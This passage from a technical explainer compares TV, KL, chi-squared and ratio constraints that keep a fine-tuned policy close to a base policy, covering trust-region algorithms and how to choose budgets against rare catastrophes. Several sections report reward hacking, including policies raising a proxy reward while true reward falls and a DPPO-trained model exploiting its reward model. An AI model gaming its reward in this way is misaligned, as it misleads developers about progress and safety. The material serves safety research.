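| Environment | Base policy | Actions, KL | Actions, chi-squared | Occupancy, KL | Occupancy, chi-squared | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −57.38 |
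| Pandemic | −12.26 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −29.57 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −599.0 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – | 9.16 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 2.35 |

Replacing KL with chi-squared on action probabilities made little difference, and results were slightly worse in three of the five tasks. Applying KL to occupancy instead of action probabilities helped in all four tasks where the two differ, and accounted for nearly all the improvement in the diabetes simulator. Replacing KL with chi-squared on occupancy improved results further in each of those four tasks, most in the gridworld.

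The pattern is less consistent when the penalty covers only the states visited, not the actions. KL then did better than chi-squared in the pandemic simulator (−10.24 against −10.68), and chi-squared barely improved on the base policy in the traffic simulator.

For the language model, a whole reply counts as a single action, so limiting the distribution of actions is the same as limiting occupancy. Chi-squared did better than KL there by 0.13, but with standard deviations of 0.07 and 0.27 across runs, this is only weak evidence that it protects better. Laidlaw and colleagues expect occupancy to matter for language models too once developers train them over long conversations or with tools.

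These figures also overstate how well every method would work in practice, because the researchers picked the best penalty weight using the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have. Chi-squared and occupancy penalties have an advantage here, since they tended to work over a wider range of weights. All the scores are averages, so they don't show how often a policy did something disastrous.

A theorem by Laidlaw and colleagues supports the case for occupancy. For any correlation r below 1 and a very broad class of divergences between action probabilities, including KL and chi-squared, they construct an environment in which some policy raises the penalised proxy reward and lowers the true reward. In this environment, the base policy has a small probability at each step, say one in 1,000, of moving from a good state to a bad state, where it then stays. The other policy is twice as likely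 to make this move. The two policies' action probabilities barely differ at any step, but the bad state's share of the discounted time spent in these two states rises from a half to about two thirds.

The penalty in that theorem averages the divergence over steps. In this example, the total KL over a trajectory is about 0.2 nats, so a strict limit on the total would restrict the change but would not distinguish it from harmless changes.

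### Errors from too little data

Chi-squared also appears in work on learning from a fixed set of human preferences. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method, trains a language model directly on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and Xie, 2024) shows that a KL penalty is too weak to stop such methods from overfitting, which here means favouring answers that look good only because the data contain little information about them. The paper's algorithm changes one line of DPO, and the change has the effect of a chi-squared penalty.

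The reason chi-squared suits this job is again Cauchy–Schwarz. If a reward model's errors have a root-mean-square size of e under β, its average error under π is at most

e √(1 + χ²)

With e = 0.05 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the bound is 0.07. KL gives no comparable bound. A model with the same e could be wrong by 50 about answers that β gives once in a million times. A policy within 1 nat of β can give such answers 9.5 percent of the time, and the model's average error on that policy's answers would then be about 4.8.

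Huang and colleagues prove that their method needs only enough data to cover the one good policy it is compared with (single-policy concentrability), rather than every policy the learner might consider. The guarantee applies to errors that more data would correct. If people consistently prefer a misleading answer, a model trained on more comparisons will learn to mislead, and the penalty can only slow that learning. Laidlaw and colleagues describe Huang's paper as primarily theoretical.

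### Limits on support

In offline reinforcement learning, a learner trains on recorded behaviour without acting in the world. Laidlaw and colleagues note that algorithms for this related problem commonly keep the learner within the distribution of the training data. One way to do this is a support limit, which permits an action only if β takes it with probability at least η in the same situation. The learner may take a permitted action with any probability.

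Neither Taylor's optimality result nor Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem gives any guarantee for behaviour that β never produces, so some limit of this kind is needed. A language model gives every token a positive probability, so η must be greater than zero to exclude any token.

A threshold on whole outcomes rules out every outcome whose probability under β is below η. An event whose total probability under β is below η therefore can't happen, since every outcome in it is also below η. However, the policy can make a single outcome certain if its probability under β is just above η. No outcome's probability can grow by more than a factor of 1/η, so expected hidden harm can't either, as with a quantilizer. But hardly any long text or car journey has a probability above any useful threshold, so in practice the designer has to apply the limit to single actions.

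The protection then applies only to single actions. With η at 1 percent, a sequence of three permitted actions can have a base probability of one in a million, and the learner can still make that sequence certain.

When the base policy is learned, the threshold removes small probabilities that the imitator assigns by mistake, but it also removes rare actions that happen to be right. In the earlier example, β's imitation of a teacher falls silent in one conversation out of 10,000. A KL budget of 9.2 nats permits permanent silence, while a threshold of one in 1,000 on each reply prevents the first silent reply and so all the later ones. The threshold would do much less against behaviour made up of plausible steps. A plan with a total log-probability of −28 nats over 100 actions has a geometric mean probability of about 76 percent per action, so its actions may never fall below the threshold.

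### A ratio limit with an allowance

A designer can combine a ratio limit with a TV limit by requiring, for every event A,

π(A) ≤ kβ(A) + δ

With δ = 0 this is a ratio limit, and with k = 1 it is a TV limit. The definition of differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics without exposing individuals, uses an inequality of the same form.

The combined form arises whenever a quantilizer works from an imitation. If the imitation β is within ε of the trusted policy τ in TV, a ratio limit of k relative to β gives

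π(A) ≤ kτ(A) + kε

With the imitation error of 0.015 from the behaviour-cloning example and k = 2, something the demonstrators would never do has a probability of at most 3 percent. With k = 100, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. To keep such events below 1 percent at k = 100, the developer would need an imitation error of at most 0.0001 over the whole trajectory. Ratio limits contain an imitator's error well when β gives the particular event a tiny probability, but a TV bound alone can't guarantee this.

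KL and chi-squared limits also imply combined limits. By Markov's inequality, a policy with a chi-squared divergence of at most C puts at most (1 + C)/k of its probability on outcomes whose ratio exceeds k. For a KL divergence of at most B nats, the bound is (B + 1/e)/ln k. With k = 100, the allowance is at most 2 percent under a chi-squared limit of 1 and at most 30 percent under a KL limit of 1 nat.

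A reward maximiser will use the whole allowance on whatever scores highest, as it does under a TV limit, so δ must not exceed the probability of disaster that people would accept. But δ can be tiny without preventing useful change. With k = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the assistant can send useful replies almost every time, and catastrophe has a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. A pure TV limit with the same ceiling on catastrophe would let the expected proxy reward rise by only 0.00001.

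## How hard is each constraint to compute and enforce in training?

All the guarantees described so far assume that the developer knows how far π is from β. A few lines of arithmetic are enough to compute this distance when there are only three possible replies. Texts of a thousand tokens have too many possible outcomes to list, and TV and KL then differ in how hard they are to calculate, estimate and train with.

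### Exact calculation

Suppose β and π each flip n coins independently, with biases that can differ by coin and by policy. The KL divergence between the two joint distributions is the sum of the n per-coin KL divergences. TV is a sum of absolute probability differences over all 2ⁿ outcomes, about 10³⁰ for 100 coins, and the absolute values prevent it from being split into one term per coin.

There is probably no efficient way to compute TV between product distributions exactly. Meel and Myrisiotis (2024), in *Total Variation Distance for Product Distributions is #P-Complete*, prove that it is as hard as counting the ways to satisfy a set of logical conditions. The hard part is finding the total probability of the outcomes that are more likely under π than under β. An outcome belongs to this set if the logarithms of its n probability ratios add up to more than zero, so the task resembles counting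 the selections of items that fit in a knapsack. Efficient algorithms exist for KL, chi-squared and Hellinger distance. *On Approximating Total Variation Distance* (2022) shows that TV stays this hard even if one of the two distributions uses at most three different biases.

Approximating TV is easier, and the same paper gives an efficient method that comes within any chosen percentage of the true value when one distribution consists of fair coins. *Computational Explorations of Total Variation Distance* (Meel, 2024) reports that other researchers have since found efficient randomised and deterministic approximation methods for any two sets of independent coins.

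The tokens of a text are not independent, though. *On Approximating Total Variation Distance* also proves that approximating TV to within a given percentage is NP-hard for sparse Bayesian networks, in which each variable depends directly on only a few others. Language models are more general, since each token can depend on all the text before it, so no fast method is likely to work for every pair of language models. KL also loses its simple formula, because the KL at each token depends on the preceding text and the developer would have to average over every text that π might write.

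### Estimation from samples

Sampling gets around much of this, because a developer can usually accept an absolute error, such as plus or minus 0.01, instead of a percentage. TV equals an average over trajectories drawn from π:

TV(π, β) = E_π[ max(0, 1 − β(x)/π(x)) ]

As with KL, the environment's probabilities cancel, so the developer can estimate total variation using only the probabilities that the two policies give to the actions taken. Each trajectory contributes a number between 0 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality, about 26,500 trajectories of any length are enough to estimate it to within 0.01 with 99 percent confidence.

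A very small TV budget takes far more work to check. If π does something once in a million trajectories that β never does, a developer needs about three million trajectories from π for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. Sampling from β instead and averaging max(0, 1 − π(x)/β(x)) gives the same expected value, sometimes with much less noise. For the earlier coin that lands tails once in a hundred flips under π and never under β, every flip drawn from β gives exactly the right answer, 0.01, while a flip drawn from π gives 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise.

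The simplest estimate of KL averages ln(π(x)/β(x)) over trajectories from π. These values have no upper limit, and a few rare trajectories can account for most of the total. Suppose π behaves like β except that once in 10,000 trajectories it writes a text to which β gives probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The KL is 0.23 nats, nearly all of it from that text. A sample of 1,000 trajectories misses the text nine times out of ten, and the estimate is then very slightly below zero, although KL is never negative. A common correction adds β(x)/π(x) − 1 to each value. This term averages zero when every outcome possible under β is also possible under π, and it keeps every value from going negative, but the estimate still omits the text's contribution whenever the sample misses it.

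With a language model, the developer can do better by calculating the exact KL between the two next-token distributions at each token of a sampled text and adding up the results. This accounts for tokens that π might have chosen but didn't. In the example, it would include the first step towards the strange text but not the later steps, because the sample never contains the choice that leads to them.

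Sampling cannot verify a limit on the worst case over all observations, because the worst case may never be sampled. Cohen and colleagues built their per-episode KL budget into the network itself, so they didn't need to check it. A designer can also guarantee a TV limit without measuring anything by using the earlier mixture of β and the unconstrained optimum, although that is a dangerous way to use the budget.

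### Why a TV penalty works badly

KL changes smoothly as π moves away from β, which suits gradient-based training. TV has a kink wherever π and β give an outcome equal probability, and it flattens out when the two policies are far apart. A trajectory that is e¹⁰ times likelier under π than under β contributes 0.99995 to the TV estimate above, and one that is e²⁰ times likelier contributes barely more, so TV provides almost no signal for moving a distant policy back toward β.

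A more basic problem with a TV penalty is that the best policy can be all-or-nothing. Under a penalty of λ × TV, moving probability from one outcome to another adds at most λ to the penalty per unit moved, so if the second outcome's reward is higher by more than λ, the learner should move all of the first outcome's probability. Under a KL penalty, the best policy balances reward against closeness to the reference policy, with β setting the balance.

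For the assistant with the satisfaction meter, when λ = 0.5, each unit of probability moved from ordinary replies to catastrophes adds 1 to the reward and 0.5 to the penalty. The best policy therefore replaces every ordinary reply and causes a catastrophe 90 percent of the time. When λ is above 1, the best policy is β itself. Intermediate policies are optimal only at exactly λ = 1, where many policies tie, so a designer who wants a TV of 0.1 needs a hard limit.

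TV penalties also fell short in experiments on language models, where their purpose was instead to keep each training update small. In *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that both KL and TV penalties did worse than the quadratic penalty they propose. They attribute this to the gradients of these two penalties, which lead either to an all-or-nothing change or to a limit based on probability ratios.

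### When the base policy is overconfident

For the Gaussian policies that many robot controllers use, KL has a closed form. If π and β have means m_π and m_β and standard deviations s_π and s_β, the KL for one action is

KL(π||β) = ln(s_β/s_π) + (s_π² + (m_π − m_β)²)/(2s_β²) − ½

The KL divergence between two Gaussian policies has a closed form, so a developer can calculate it instantly, without sampling. Its weakness is that the formula divides by s_β², the variance of policy β, so the KL can become very large when s_β is small. If the means differ by 0.1 and both standard deviations are 0.1, the KL is 0.5 nats. If only s_β then shrinks to 0.001, the KL rises to about 10,000 nats, while TV rises only from 0.38 to 0.98.

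Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found that the variance of base policies trained in the usual way does shrink like this. A network that learns a mean and a variance by maximum likelihood fits them to the demonstrations, and nothing in the data makes the variance large elsewhere. In a task where a robotic hand opens a door, the network's variance was small along the demonstrated movements and fell to nearly zero away from them. The policy was most certain in unfamiliar states, where it should have been least certain.

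The KL can then become large enough to cause numerical errors, and its gradient grows as 1/s_β². In the example above, the gradient for an action 0.1 away from the base policy's mean rises from 10 to 100,000. Training becomes slow and unstable because the penalty pulls the learner towards the base policy's mean in states where that mean is mostly a guess.

Setting a minimum variance would prevent the numerical errors, but Rudner and colleagues argue that it would keep the learner close to bad guesses. Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails, have the same problem less severely. Rudner and colleagues instead use a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. This considerably improved learning on simulated walking and hand-manipulation tasks.

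This remedy helps learning more than safety. If the base distribution is wide in an unfamiliar state, the learner can take almost any action there with little KL divergence. The constraint therefore restricts the learner least where the demonstrations give the least information about what people would do. A pessimistic imitator also detects unfamiliar states, but it asks for help in them.

### From TRPO to PPO

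Much of the practical work on these distances concerns trust regions rather than safety. A trust region keeps each update small so that data from the old policy remain informative about the new one.

Schulman and colleagues proved their guarantee for such updates in terms of TV. To obtain an algorithm, they replaced the squared TV with KL, using TV² ≤ KL, a weaker form of Pinsker's inequality. With the resulting penalty, updates provably never lower the true return if the learner knows the value of every action exactly. But the penalty is impractically strong, so training would proceed in tiny steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a largest advantage of 1 (an action's advantage is how much better it is than the old policy's average), the penalty subtracts 39,600 units of return for each nat of KL in the worst state.

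Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) replaces the KL penalty with a limit on KL, which allows larger steps. Limiting KL in every state would create too many constraints to solve, so TRPO limits the average KL over the states that the old policy visits, rather than the maximum over all states. TRPO lacks the penalty method's proven guarantee, but in the paper's experiments the average worked about as well as the maximum.

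TRPO limits KL(old||new) rather than KL(new||old), the order used for safety. With a budget of 0.01 nats, a single update can therefore give a probability of about 1 percent to an action that the old policy never takes.

TRPO also needs second-order information about the policy, which takes a lot of computation for large networks. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), introduced in 2017, is much simpler. For each sampled action, it computes the ratio r of the new probability to the old one. Its objective favors raising the probability of an action with positive advantage only until r exceeds 1 + ε, and lowering the probability of an action with negative advantage only until r falls below 1 − ε. A typical ε is 0.2.

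PPO's clipping resembles a quantilizer's limit on the probability ratio but guarantees much less. It applies only to sampled actions, and it only removes the gradient that would push their ratios further past the threshold. Updates for other actions can still move a ratio past the threshold, since all the probabilities depend on the same network. Yao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that clipping neither strictly bounds the ratio nor enforces a well-defined limit on divergence.

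### DPPO replaces the ratio with a distance

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* argues that PPO's test suits language models badly because their vocabularies contain many unlikely tokens. For a given preceding text, half the average of |r − 1| under the old policy equals the TV between the next-token distributions. PPO in effect estimates this average from one token. Yao and colleagues calculate the variance of |r − 1| as chi-squared minus 4TV², which can be enormous when the probabilities of rare tokens change. Rare tokens come up often enough for this to matter, since 7.8 percent of the sampled tokens in text from one Qwen3 model had a probability of 0.01 or less.

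The paper's algorithm, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), keeps PPO's structure but changes the test for blocking updates. It blocks an update only if the update would push the token's probability further from its old value and the distance between the old and new distributions already exceeds a threshold δ.

Two bounds motivate the change. Let the text have at most T tokens and a reward between −ξ and ξ, and let L be the improvement that the learner estimates from texts by the old policy. If D is the largest TV at any token in any context, and S is the expected sum of the TVs over a text by the old policy, then

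true improvement ≥ L − 2ξT(T − 1)D²

true improvement ≥ L − 4ξS

The error in L comes from ignoring how a change at one token affects the tokens after it. The first bound estimates that effect by adding up the per-token TVs of the remaining text. The second uses the fact that no TV can exceed 1, so it avoids the factor of T² and works better for long texts.

These bounds support the form of the algorithm more than its settings. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the first bound guarantees an error smaller than the full range of the reward only if D is below about 0.001. The second bound requires S to be below 0.5, or an average of 0.0005 per token. The experiments use TV thresholds of 0.15 and 0.2 per token. Most tokens may change far less than that, but DPPO does not limit the sum of the changes.

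Calculating the full distance would also take too much memory. One round of the larger experiments generates 4,096 texts of up to 16,384 tokens. With a vocabulary of 150,000, storing every next-token probability could take about ten trillion numbers. The paper therefore offers two approximations:

- The Binary approximation records only whether the model chose the sampled token or any other. TV then reduces to the change in that one token's probability.
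- The Top-K approximation keeps the old policy's 20 most likely tokens and the sampled token separate, and lumps the rest together as "other".

Both estimates are lower bounds on the true distance, by the same data-processing argument as the single-event inequality, so a policy can pass the test while its true distance is above δ. In one training run, the top 20 tokens covered 99.4 percent of the probability at the start and 99.9 percent after 100 steps, so the Top-K error in TV is small. For a safety limit, however, the tail may contain the tokens that matter. If one of them becomes a thousand times more likely and another loses the same amount of probability, the total probability of the "other" category does not change.

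The table shows how three changes look under the Binary approximation. The paper uses the first two as examples.

| Token's probability | Ratio | TV | KL(old‖new) | KL(new‖old) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² | 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0095 | 0.036 |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹ | 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 1.06 |

With ε = 0.2, PPO would block further movement in the second and third cases but not in the first, which moves the most probability. DPPO with a KL threshold of 0.05, the value used in the experiments, blocks further movement in the first and third cases. A TV threshold of 0.2 allows all three, including the change of 0.19 that the paper presents as the dangerous one, while a threshold of 0.15 would block that change.

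### What the DPPO experiments found

The first experiments tested stability by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time. With a stable algorithm, the model should eventually solve them all. It came close with DPPO, but training collapsed with methods that had no trust region, even at very small learning rates.

The program that generates text and the program that trains the model give slightly different probabilities, even with identical parameters. DPPO stayed stable when it measured distance from the probabilities recorded during generation, but its performance collapsed when it used probabilities recalculated by the training program. Using the recorded probabilities also reduces training compute by about 25 percent.

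To find which updates caused the instability, the researchers then took an unstable method and blocked only the updates that penalised a token whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. This stabilised training, although such updates made up no more than 0.5 percent of the total. Raising the threshold to 0.8 blocked too few updates to stabilise training.

In another experiment, the model learned considerably faster without PPO's clipping on tokens with a probability below 0.1. The tokens clipped most often included numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait", "Thus" and "Since", which help organise a chain of reasoning. This is good evidence that large relative increases in the probability of rare tokens can be useful.

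In five larger experiments on Qwen3 models with 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and achieved better final results on problems from a mathematics competition. GRPO is a variant of PPO that scores each answer relative to the average of several answers to the same question. The Binary and Top-K versions of DPPO performed about equally well, and results changed little for TV thresholds between 0.10 and 0.20.

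Another experiment used a learned reward model. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of answers, for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters.

| Model | Win rate, corrected for length | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.39 | 69.38 |
| GRPO | 77.05 | 72.20 |
| DPPO | 80.90 | 79.93 |

These results come from step 150. By step 450, the reward under DPPO had risen from 51.32 to 70.27, but the later models did worse on AlpacaEval, which the researchers attributed to reward hacking. Training stayed stable under DPPO while the model learned to exploit its reward, so stability alone is weak evidence that a model is becoming better or safer.

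### Later trust regions

Yao and colleagues' algorithm, DRPO, replaces DPPO's all-or-nothing test with a gradual one. The update weakens as a token's probability moves away from its old value, reaches zero when the change equals a threshold δ, and reverses beyond it. DRPO matched or beat the other methods in all six of the paper's settings. The paper reports a threshold of 12.5, which is puzzling because a probability cannot change by more than 1. Taken literally, this threshold would keep every update between 92 and 108 percent of its normal strength, and the reversal would never happen. The figure may refer to a different scaling of the formula.

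In *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that a change early in a text affects everything after it. Their algorithm, CPPO, sets a limit that is 25 percent looser at the last token than at the first. It also keeps a running average of the TVs and tightens the limit when that average gets too high. The table compares its scores with DPPO's on competition mathematics.

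| Qwen3 model | DPPO | CPPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 28.19 | 31.88 |
| 1.7B-Base | 10.90 | 12.78 |
| 8B-Base | 28.89 | 31.11 |
| 30B-A3B-Base | 49.23 | 54.79 |

Each figure is the best score during training, which overstates both methods' performance. A version of CPPO with KL in place of TV did about as well, so in this setting how the algorithm distributes the limit over the text seems to matter more than whether it uses TV or KL.

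CPPO's limit on the running average of the TVs is far too loose to constrain a whole trajectory. In the runs that fixed this limit at 0.015, the TVs over an 8,000-token text could add up to more than 100, and a sum above 1 gives no bound on the trajectory TV. For the base models, the algorithm sets the limit between a minimum and twice that minimum, based partly on the divergences in the text. This avoids blocking useful exploration early on, but a safety limit should not become looser because a policy has moved further away.

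*Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) limits the variance of the probability ratio, which is the chi-squared divergence. It justifies this by showing that for small changes, KL in either order is about half of chi-squared. The approximation fails for rare events. When an event's probability rises from one in a million to one in ten, half the chi-squared is nearly 5,000 times the KL. The method improved average scores by up to 17 percent over methods with clipping. Yao and colleagues object that the method can still give unlikely tokens unlimited weight in an update.

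### A moving anchor and a fixed one

All these algorithms measure distance from the policy that generated the latest data, which changes every round, whereas a safety constraint measures distance from a β that stays fixed throughout training.

In the earlier coin example, a hundred small updates raised the probability from 0.5 to 0.6, but a rare event's probability can grow by a much larger factor. Suppose a token starts at a probability of one in a million, and each round raises it by 28 percent, the upper clipping threshold in several of these experiments. After 38 rounds its probability exceeds 1 percent, more than ten thousand times its original value, even though every round stayed within the threshold.

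DPPO could allow this growth in a single round. A TV threshold of 0.2 does not block a rare token until its probability has risen by 0.2. This makes sense for exploration, where a word such as "Wait" may start a useful correction and a bad guess leads only to one wrong answer to a mathematics problem. But a safety constraint exists largely to limit this kind of growth. If the token begins a command to delete a company's records, a rise from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻², which DPPO treats as negligible, makes the deletion a hundred times more likely.

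A developer can combine both kinds of anchor, using a trust region to keep training stable and a KL limit or penalty to keep the policy near β. The fixed anchor requires the developer to keep a second model in memory and run it on every text the learner generates.

A trust region can also enforce safety limits directly if designers can specify what to avoid. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) assumes that the designer has cost functions and a maximum acceptable average for each. Its algorithm, C-TRPO, adds a term to TRPO's KL that grows to infinity as a policy approaches one of these maximums, so the trust region contains only policies that meet them. The maximums stay fixed when the trust region is re-centered on a new policy.

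With the exact form of C-TRPO, a policy that starts in the safe set would never leave it. The practical version estimates costs from samples, which usually miss rare disasters, and includes a recovery step for when the policy becomes unsafe. C-TRPO also does not protect against harms that the designer did not think to include, whereas keeping the policy close to a trusted one can protect against some of them.

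### Do developers still use a KL penalty to a fixed reference?

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all the leading language models were trained with a penalty for distance from the original model. That is no longer true of published training methods in general. DAPO, a 2025 recipe for training reasoning models, dropped the penalty. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* explicitly omits it to concentrate on the task reward, and describes this as consistent with earlier practice. The DPPO objective in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* doesn't include it either.

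Yao and colleagues report that Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 and k2.5 models use online mirror descent. This method penalises divergence but belongs to the trust-region family, so a training recipe can include a divergence penalty without having a fixed anchor.

Most of this evidence concerns mathematics and other tasks where a program can check the answer. On these tasks, developers have less reason to fear that a high reward is misleading, and a model that learns long chains of reasoning may have to move far from its original behaviour. The evidence does not establish what developers do when they train on human preferences. It also does not establish what the leading companies do with their flagship models, since these companies rarely publish complete training objectives.

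Unless training constrains the policy relative to a fixed reference model, none of the bounds on rare events applies to the finished model, even if the developer carefully controlled each update. The developer can estimate the finished model's KL divergence from the original after training, but the estimate may miss rare changes.

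## What does a given budget mean, and how would one choose it?

A developer who holds the finished policy close to a fixed β still has to decide how close. TV and KL both describe how easily an observer could tell the two policies apart, but that alone is not enough to determine which budget is safe.

### What a TV budget means

Suppose someone flips a fair coin to decide whether π or β drives the van, then shows an observer the full record of one trip. The observer knows the probabilities that both policies give to every possible record. The best strategy is to guess π whenever the record is likelier under π than under β. If A is the set of such records, the guess is right with probability

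½ π(A) + ½ (1 − β(A)) = ½ (1 + TV)

because A is the event whose probability differs most between the two policies. At a TV of 0.01, even a perfect observer is right only 50.5 percent of the time. At a TV of 1, the observer is always right.

By the earlier coupling argument, TV is also the smallest possible probability that two runs on shared random numbers differ. So a policy at a TV of 0.01 from β behaves like β with one trip in a hundred replaced by a different one.

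### What a KL budget means

KL measures how quickly evidence builds up over many runs. By Bayes' rule, each run x multiplies the observer's odds in favour of π over β by π(x)/β(x), which adds ln(π(x)/β(x)) to the log odds. If π generates the runs, the average addition per run is KL(π||β).

Going from even odds to 100 to 1 takes ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, of evidence. An observer therefore needs roughly 230 flips to recognise the 0.6 coin, at 0.02 nats per flip, and roughly 460 trips to recognise a driver at 0.01 nats per trip. By Stein's lemma, if the observer must recognise π with some fixed probability, such as 95 percent, the best test's chance of mistaking β for π after n runs falls roughly as e^(−n·KL).

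The smaller budget in the silent-teacher experiment, ten nats, corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. If an observer starts out thinking β is 22,000 times as likely as π, one episode from a policy that uses the whole budget would, on average, leave them undecided between the two.

KL measures the average evidence per run, and a small fraction of runs can supply nearly all of it. The earlier policy has probability 0.01 of doing something that β does with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Its KL is about 23 nats, yet an observer who sees one run correctly guesses which policy produced it only 50.5 percent of the time. About 99 percent of the policy's runs contain almost no evidence, while the rest contain about 2,300 nats each.

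### Working back from a tolerated risk

To choose a budget for safety, a developer can start from the highest probability of catastrophe per run that people would accept, r, and find the largest budget whose worst case stays at r. Suppose r is 10⁻⁴ and β causes the catastrophe with probability p = 10⁻⁶. The TV budget is r − p, or just under 10⁻⁴, and the ratio limit is r/p, or 100. For KL, the developer puts q = r into the single-event inequality. When r is small, this gives

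B ≈ r ln(r/p) − r + p

which is 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ nats here.

The table shows how much room each budget leaves for learning. In the third column, the reward is an outcome's percentile rank under β, so the base policy averages 50. The last column shows the results for the same budgets if the true p is ten times the developer's estimate.

| Constraint | Largest budget | Best average percentile | Worst-case risk if p is really 10⁻⁵ |
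|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 50.01 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| KL | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ nats | 50.8 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Chi-squared | 0.0098 | 52.9 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Probability ratio | 100 | 99.5 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |

All four budgets cap the catastrophe's probability at one in 10,000 if p is right, but only the ratio limit leaves the learner much room to improve. In the example of the assistant and its satisfaction meter, useful replies make up 10 percent of β's output. That share can rise to 10.01 percent under the TV budget, about 10.8 percent under the KL budget, and almost 100 percent under the ratio limit.

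### How much reward each budget permits

The TV budget permits a gain in expected reward of at most about one ten-thousandth of the reward's range.

The corresponding result for KL starts from an inequality due to Donsker and Varadhan, which holds for every t > 0:

t (E_π[R] − E_β[R]) ≤ KL(π||β) + ln E_β[ e^(t(R − E_β[R])) ]

A reward is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if the last term never exceeds t²σ²/2, which roughly means that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Choosing t to make the bound as tight as possible gives

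E_π[R] − E_β[R] ≤ σ √(2B)

With B at 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ nats, the learner can gain at most 0.027σ. If the reward is normally distributed under β and the learner controls its outcomes, it can reach this bound by shifting the whole distribution up by that amount. Under the ratio limit of 100, which has the same worst-case risk, the same learner could keep only the best 1 percent of β's outcomes. These average 2.7σ above the mean, about a hundred times the gain under the KL budget.

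Any reward that lies in an interval of length M is sub-Gaussian with σ at most M/2, so the KL budget allows a gain of up to 1.3 percent of M, far more than the TV budget allows. For the heavy-tailed rewards that Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso studied, no such σ exists, so the bound fails.

### Budgets in practice

A budget of 10 nats is about 28,000 times the one just calculated. For 10 nats to limit the probability of a catastrophe to one in 10,000 in the worst case, β would have to assign it a probability below about 10⁻⁴³⁰⁰⁰. Cohen and colleagues describe the KL constraint in their experiment as "fairly tight". The constraint may be tight by the standards of fine-tuning, since a learner held to 10 nats struggled even to keep the teacher silent, but it is extremely loose as a bound on rare catastrophes.

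The TV thresholds of 0.1 to 0.2 used in recent language-model training don't provide this guarantee either, because they apply to single tokens and are measured against an anchor policy that changes during training.

This doesn't mean that a policy trained with 10 nats will probably cause a catastrophe, because the learner may have much better uses for its budget. But the case for safety then depends on what the reward favours and what training finds, since the budget alone doesn't guarantee safety.

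The tolerated risk also has to reflect how often the system runs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, produce one such output a day on average. If the queries are independent, the chance of at least one on a given day is 63 percent.

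At the risk of 10⁻⁴ used above, the same traffic would produce a hundred catastrophes a day. A developer who would accept a 1 percent chance of any catastrophe in a million runs needs r to be about 10⁻⁸. If β causes the catastrophe with probability p = 10⁻⁶, no KL or TV budget is small enough, because even an exact copy of β exceeds the target. If p is instead 10⁻¹⁰, a KL budget of 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ nats meets the target.

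### What the developer has to know

A TV budget limits the added risk without any estimate of p. It applies to every event at once, including disasters nobody has thought of. The developer needs p only to limit the total risk, which is at most p plus the budget.

A KL limit can give the same kind of assurance through Pinsker's inequality, but only with a much smaller budget. Holding the added risk of every event to 10⁻⁴, whatever its base probability, requires a budget of 2 × 10⁻⁸ nats, about 18,000 times smaller than the budget for a known p of 10⁻⁶. A ratio limit would have to be about 1.0001 instead of 100. The extra room that KL and ratio limits offer therefore depends on knowing that the catastrophe is rare under β.

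An upper bound on p is enough, and the last column of the table shows how much an error in it matters. If the true p is ten times the estimate, the worst case is ten times as high under the ratio limit but less than twice as high under KL. Under a KL limit, the worst case depends on p only through a logarithm, so a bad estimate of p changes it little, just as a safer β does.

### Estimating p by sampling

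The simplest method is to run β many times and count the catastrophes. Three million runs without one support an upper bound of 10⁻⁶ on the probability of catastrophe per run, with 95 percent confidence. That many runs is feasible for a language model writing short replies but not for a van on real roads. The method also requires a person or program to recognise the event in every transcript where it occurs.

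Estimating the probability takes many more runs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calculates that plain sampling needs about 10¹¹ runs to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁹ with a standard error of 10 percent of that value.

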